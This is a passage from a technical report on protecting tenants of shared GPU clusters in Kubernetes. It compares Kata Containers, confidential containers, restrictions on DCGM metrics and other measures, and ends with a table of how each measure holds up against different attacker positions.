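| Container Toolkit | Host | Each virtual machine |
| DCGM Exporter | Host | Not installed by default |
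| MIG Manager | Host | Not installed |
| Device plugin and validator | Host | Host, in versions made for virtual machines |
| Node Feature Discovery | Host | Host |
| VFIO Manager and Confidential Computing Manager | Not installed | Host |
| Kata runtime and QEMU, the hypervisor | Not installed | Host |

A tenant who exploits the toolkit or driver in this design becomes root in a virtual machine that runs only their own pod. That should contain NVIDIAScape, which Wiz used to get root on the host, and the driver flaws in NVIDIA's 2026 bulletins. It should also contain GPUBreach, because NVIDIA requires the IOMMU for Kata. The IOMMU limits the card to its own virtual machine's memory, so the attacker could corrupt only the driver in that machine.

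Updates should also be easier, because the driver is part of the virtual machine's image. A pod gets the new version when it restarts, without stopping other tenants' jobs. A tenant who delays the restart mainly endangers their own pod.

An attacker can still try to break out through QEMU, and a virtual machine doesn't help if the attacker reaches the host another way. SemiAnalysis's testers escaped from containers but didn't try to break out of the virtual machine the containers ran in. According to KBY Technologies, malicious code turned up on hypervisors at NHN Cloud, though the company hasn't explained how it got there. The operator's controller and host agents also remain, so someone who can change their images can still get root on the node.

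Passing through a whole card gives better protection than vGPU, which leaves NVIDIA's kernel module and the privileged vGPU Manager on the host.

The biggest drawback of Kata is that it limits GPU sharing. NVIDIA says all GPUs on a node must go to one Kata virtual machine, so an eight-GPU server can serve only one tenant at a time. However, Kata's guide describes pods with one physical GPU each, at least for its confidential mode, so the restriction may reflect what NVIDIA supports more than what is technically possible. A node set up for Kata can't run ordinary GPU containers, and its host must not have an NVIDIA driver installed.

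The provider also loses its usual GPU metrics, since the host can no longer read the card. Chainguard's chart lets the exporter connect to DCGM over vsock, a channel between a host and its virtual machines, so a provider could probably restore the metrics by running DCGM inside each virtual machine.

Kata's developers regularly run a sample GPU program and a small AI application in this set-up. These runs show that the set-up works, but they don't test whether an attacker could escape from it.

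### Confidential containers

Like Kata, confidential containers protect the host from the tenant, but they also protect the tenant's data from the host. This helps when an attacker already controls a node or the operator's images. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory using AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, and the GPU runs in its own protected mode.

The tenant's keys stay on a separate server, which releases them only after attestation, a check of signed evidence about the virtual machine's hardware and software. The virtual machine can also download its own container images and verify their signatures, so root on the host can't replace them without detection.

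Confidential GPUs still depend on software that runs on the host. On OpenShift, this includes the VFIO Manager, the Confidential Computing Manager and a device plugin (Red Hat, 2026). An attacker who controls these components could stop tenants' jobs but shouldn't be able to read their data.

This protection requires recent hardware, such as NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, and limits GPU sharing. *C8s* (2026) explains that the GPU's protected mode ties it to one virtual machine, so each pod needs a whole GPU or hardware partition. Pods can share a GPU only if the entire node runs inside one virtual machine. The tenants on that node then share a kernel again, and a driver flaw would let one of them reach the others.

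*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, identifies attack routes through the processor's protections, the connection between processor and GPU, and the GPU itself. It also cites earlier work on GPU side channels. Encryption hides memory contents but not how long an operation takes, so a neighbour may still infer information from timing.

### Restricting metrics

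Providers have good reasons to collect detailed GPU metrics. The exporter can report memory errors, failed NVLink transfers and how long heat or a power limit has slowed a card, which helps administrators find failing hardware. Counts of corrected memory errors might also reveal a Rowhammer attack in progress. Per-pod readings help with billing and finding waste. *Whose GPUs are these, anyway?* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, opens with a cost review in which GPUs were the largest item on the infrastructure bill and someone asked whether anybody was using them.

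Providers can keep these metrics but limit who sees them, most simply with a network policy that lets only Prometheus connect to the exporter on port 9400. This keeps tenants from reading the metrics and blocks the crash attack that Markovic reported. The policy can select the exporter's pods by the label `app.kubernetes.io/component=nvidia-dcgm-exporter`, which the operator has added since version 26.7.2. The policy works only if the cluster's network plugin enforces it, and it may not apply if the exporter uses the host's network.

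Encryption (TLS) and a login protect the metrics port even when it is on the host's network. Chainguard's chart can generate its own certificate but lists this as not recommended for production. If administrators want Prometheus to identify itself with a certificate, they need to choose `RequireAndVerifyClientCert`, because the chart describes the other values as insecure. Someone also has to renew the certificates and keep Prometheus's credentials safe.

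An administrator who publishes pod labels should list the permitted ones in `podLabelAllowlistRegex`, because the exporter publishes every label if the list is empty. An entry such as `^app$` allows only the label `app`. The list doesn't remove the names of pods, containers or namespaces, but Prometheus can drop those before it stores the readings. Administrators could then no longer bill by pod, so dropping the names makes more sense in a second copy of the data that tenants can query.

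If tenants can query Prometheus, the provider has to restrict each tenant to its own metrics there, not only in the dashboard, as the unrestricted key in SemiAnalysis's audit showed. A safer design puts a proxy in front of Prometheus. The proxy identifies the tenant and adds its namespace to every query, and tenants never get a key that works without the proxy. For example, the proxy rewrites tenant A's query for `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL` as `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL{namespace="tenant-a"}`. Network rules must also stop tenants from connecting to Prometheus directly.

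On time-sliced GPUs, each tenant's readings include its neighbours' use, so the provider would also have to withhold utilisation, memory and power metrics. A tenant could still get similar figures by running `nvidia-smi` in its own container.

### Measures by attacker position

A dash means little or no effect.

| Measure | Tenant with a GPU pod | Network access only | Controls an agent or node | Can change configuration or images | Evidence |
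|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and toolkit in the host image | — | — | Fewer tokens and host mounts to misuse | Little, as they can turn the pods back on | In production use |
| NRI plugin | Limits who can request management devices | — | Fewer host mounts | — | Not recommended for production |
| Baseline policy in tenants' namespaces | Blocks privileged pods, but not GPU flaws | — | Limits stolen tenant credentials | Only with added rules for the operator's objects | Built into Kubernetes |
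| Pinned and signed images | — | — | — | Stops replaced images; needs a rule against edited settings | Recommended |
| User namespaces | Would weaken toolkit escapes, but not driver flaws | — | — | — | Tested on other flaws; GPU support unclear |
| gVisor | Blocks most kernel bugs and some driver bugs | — | — | — | A toolkit escape exposed host files in a test |
| Kata Containers | Confines toolkit and driver flaws to a virtual machine | No exporter by default | Fewer NVIDIA agents on the host | — | Tested for function |
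| Confidential containers | Same as Kata | Same as Kata | Protects data, but not availability | Protects data, but not availability | Tested for function; one security study |
| Network policy on port 9400 | Blocks reading and crashing the exporter | Same | — | — | Recommended |
| TLS and a login for metrics | Blocks reading without credentials | Same | — | — | Recommended |
| Label allowlist | Hides some details | Same | — | — | Recommended |
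| Tenant limits on queries | Hides other tenants' readings, except on shared cards | Blocks queries without a login | — | — | An audit showed that filtering only the dashboard fails |
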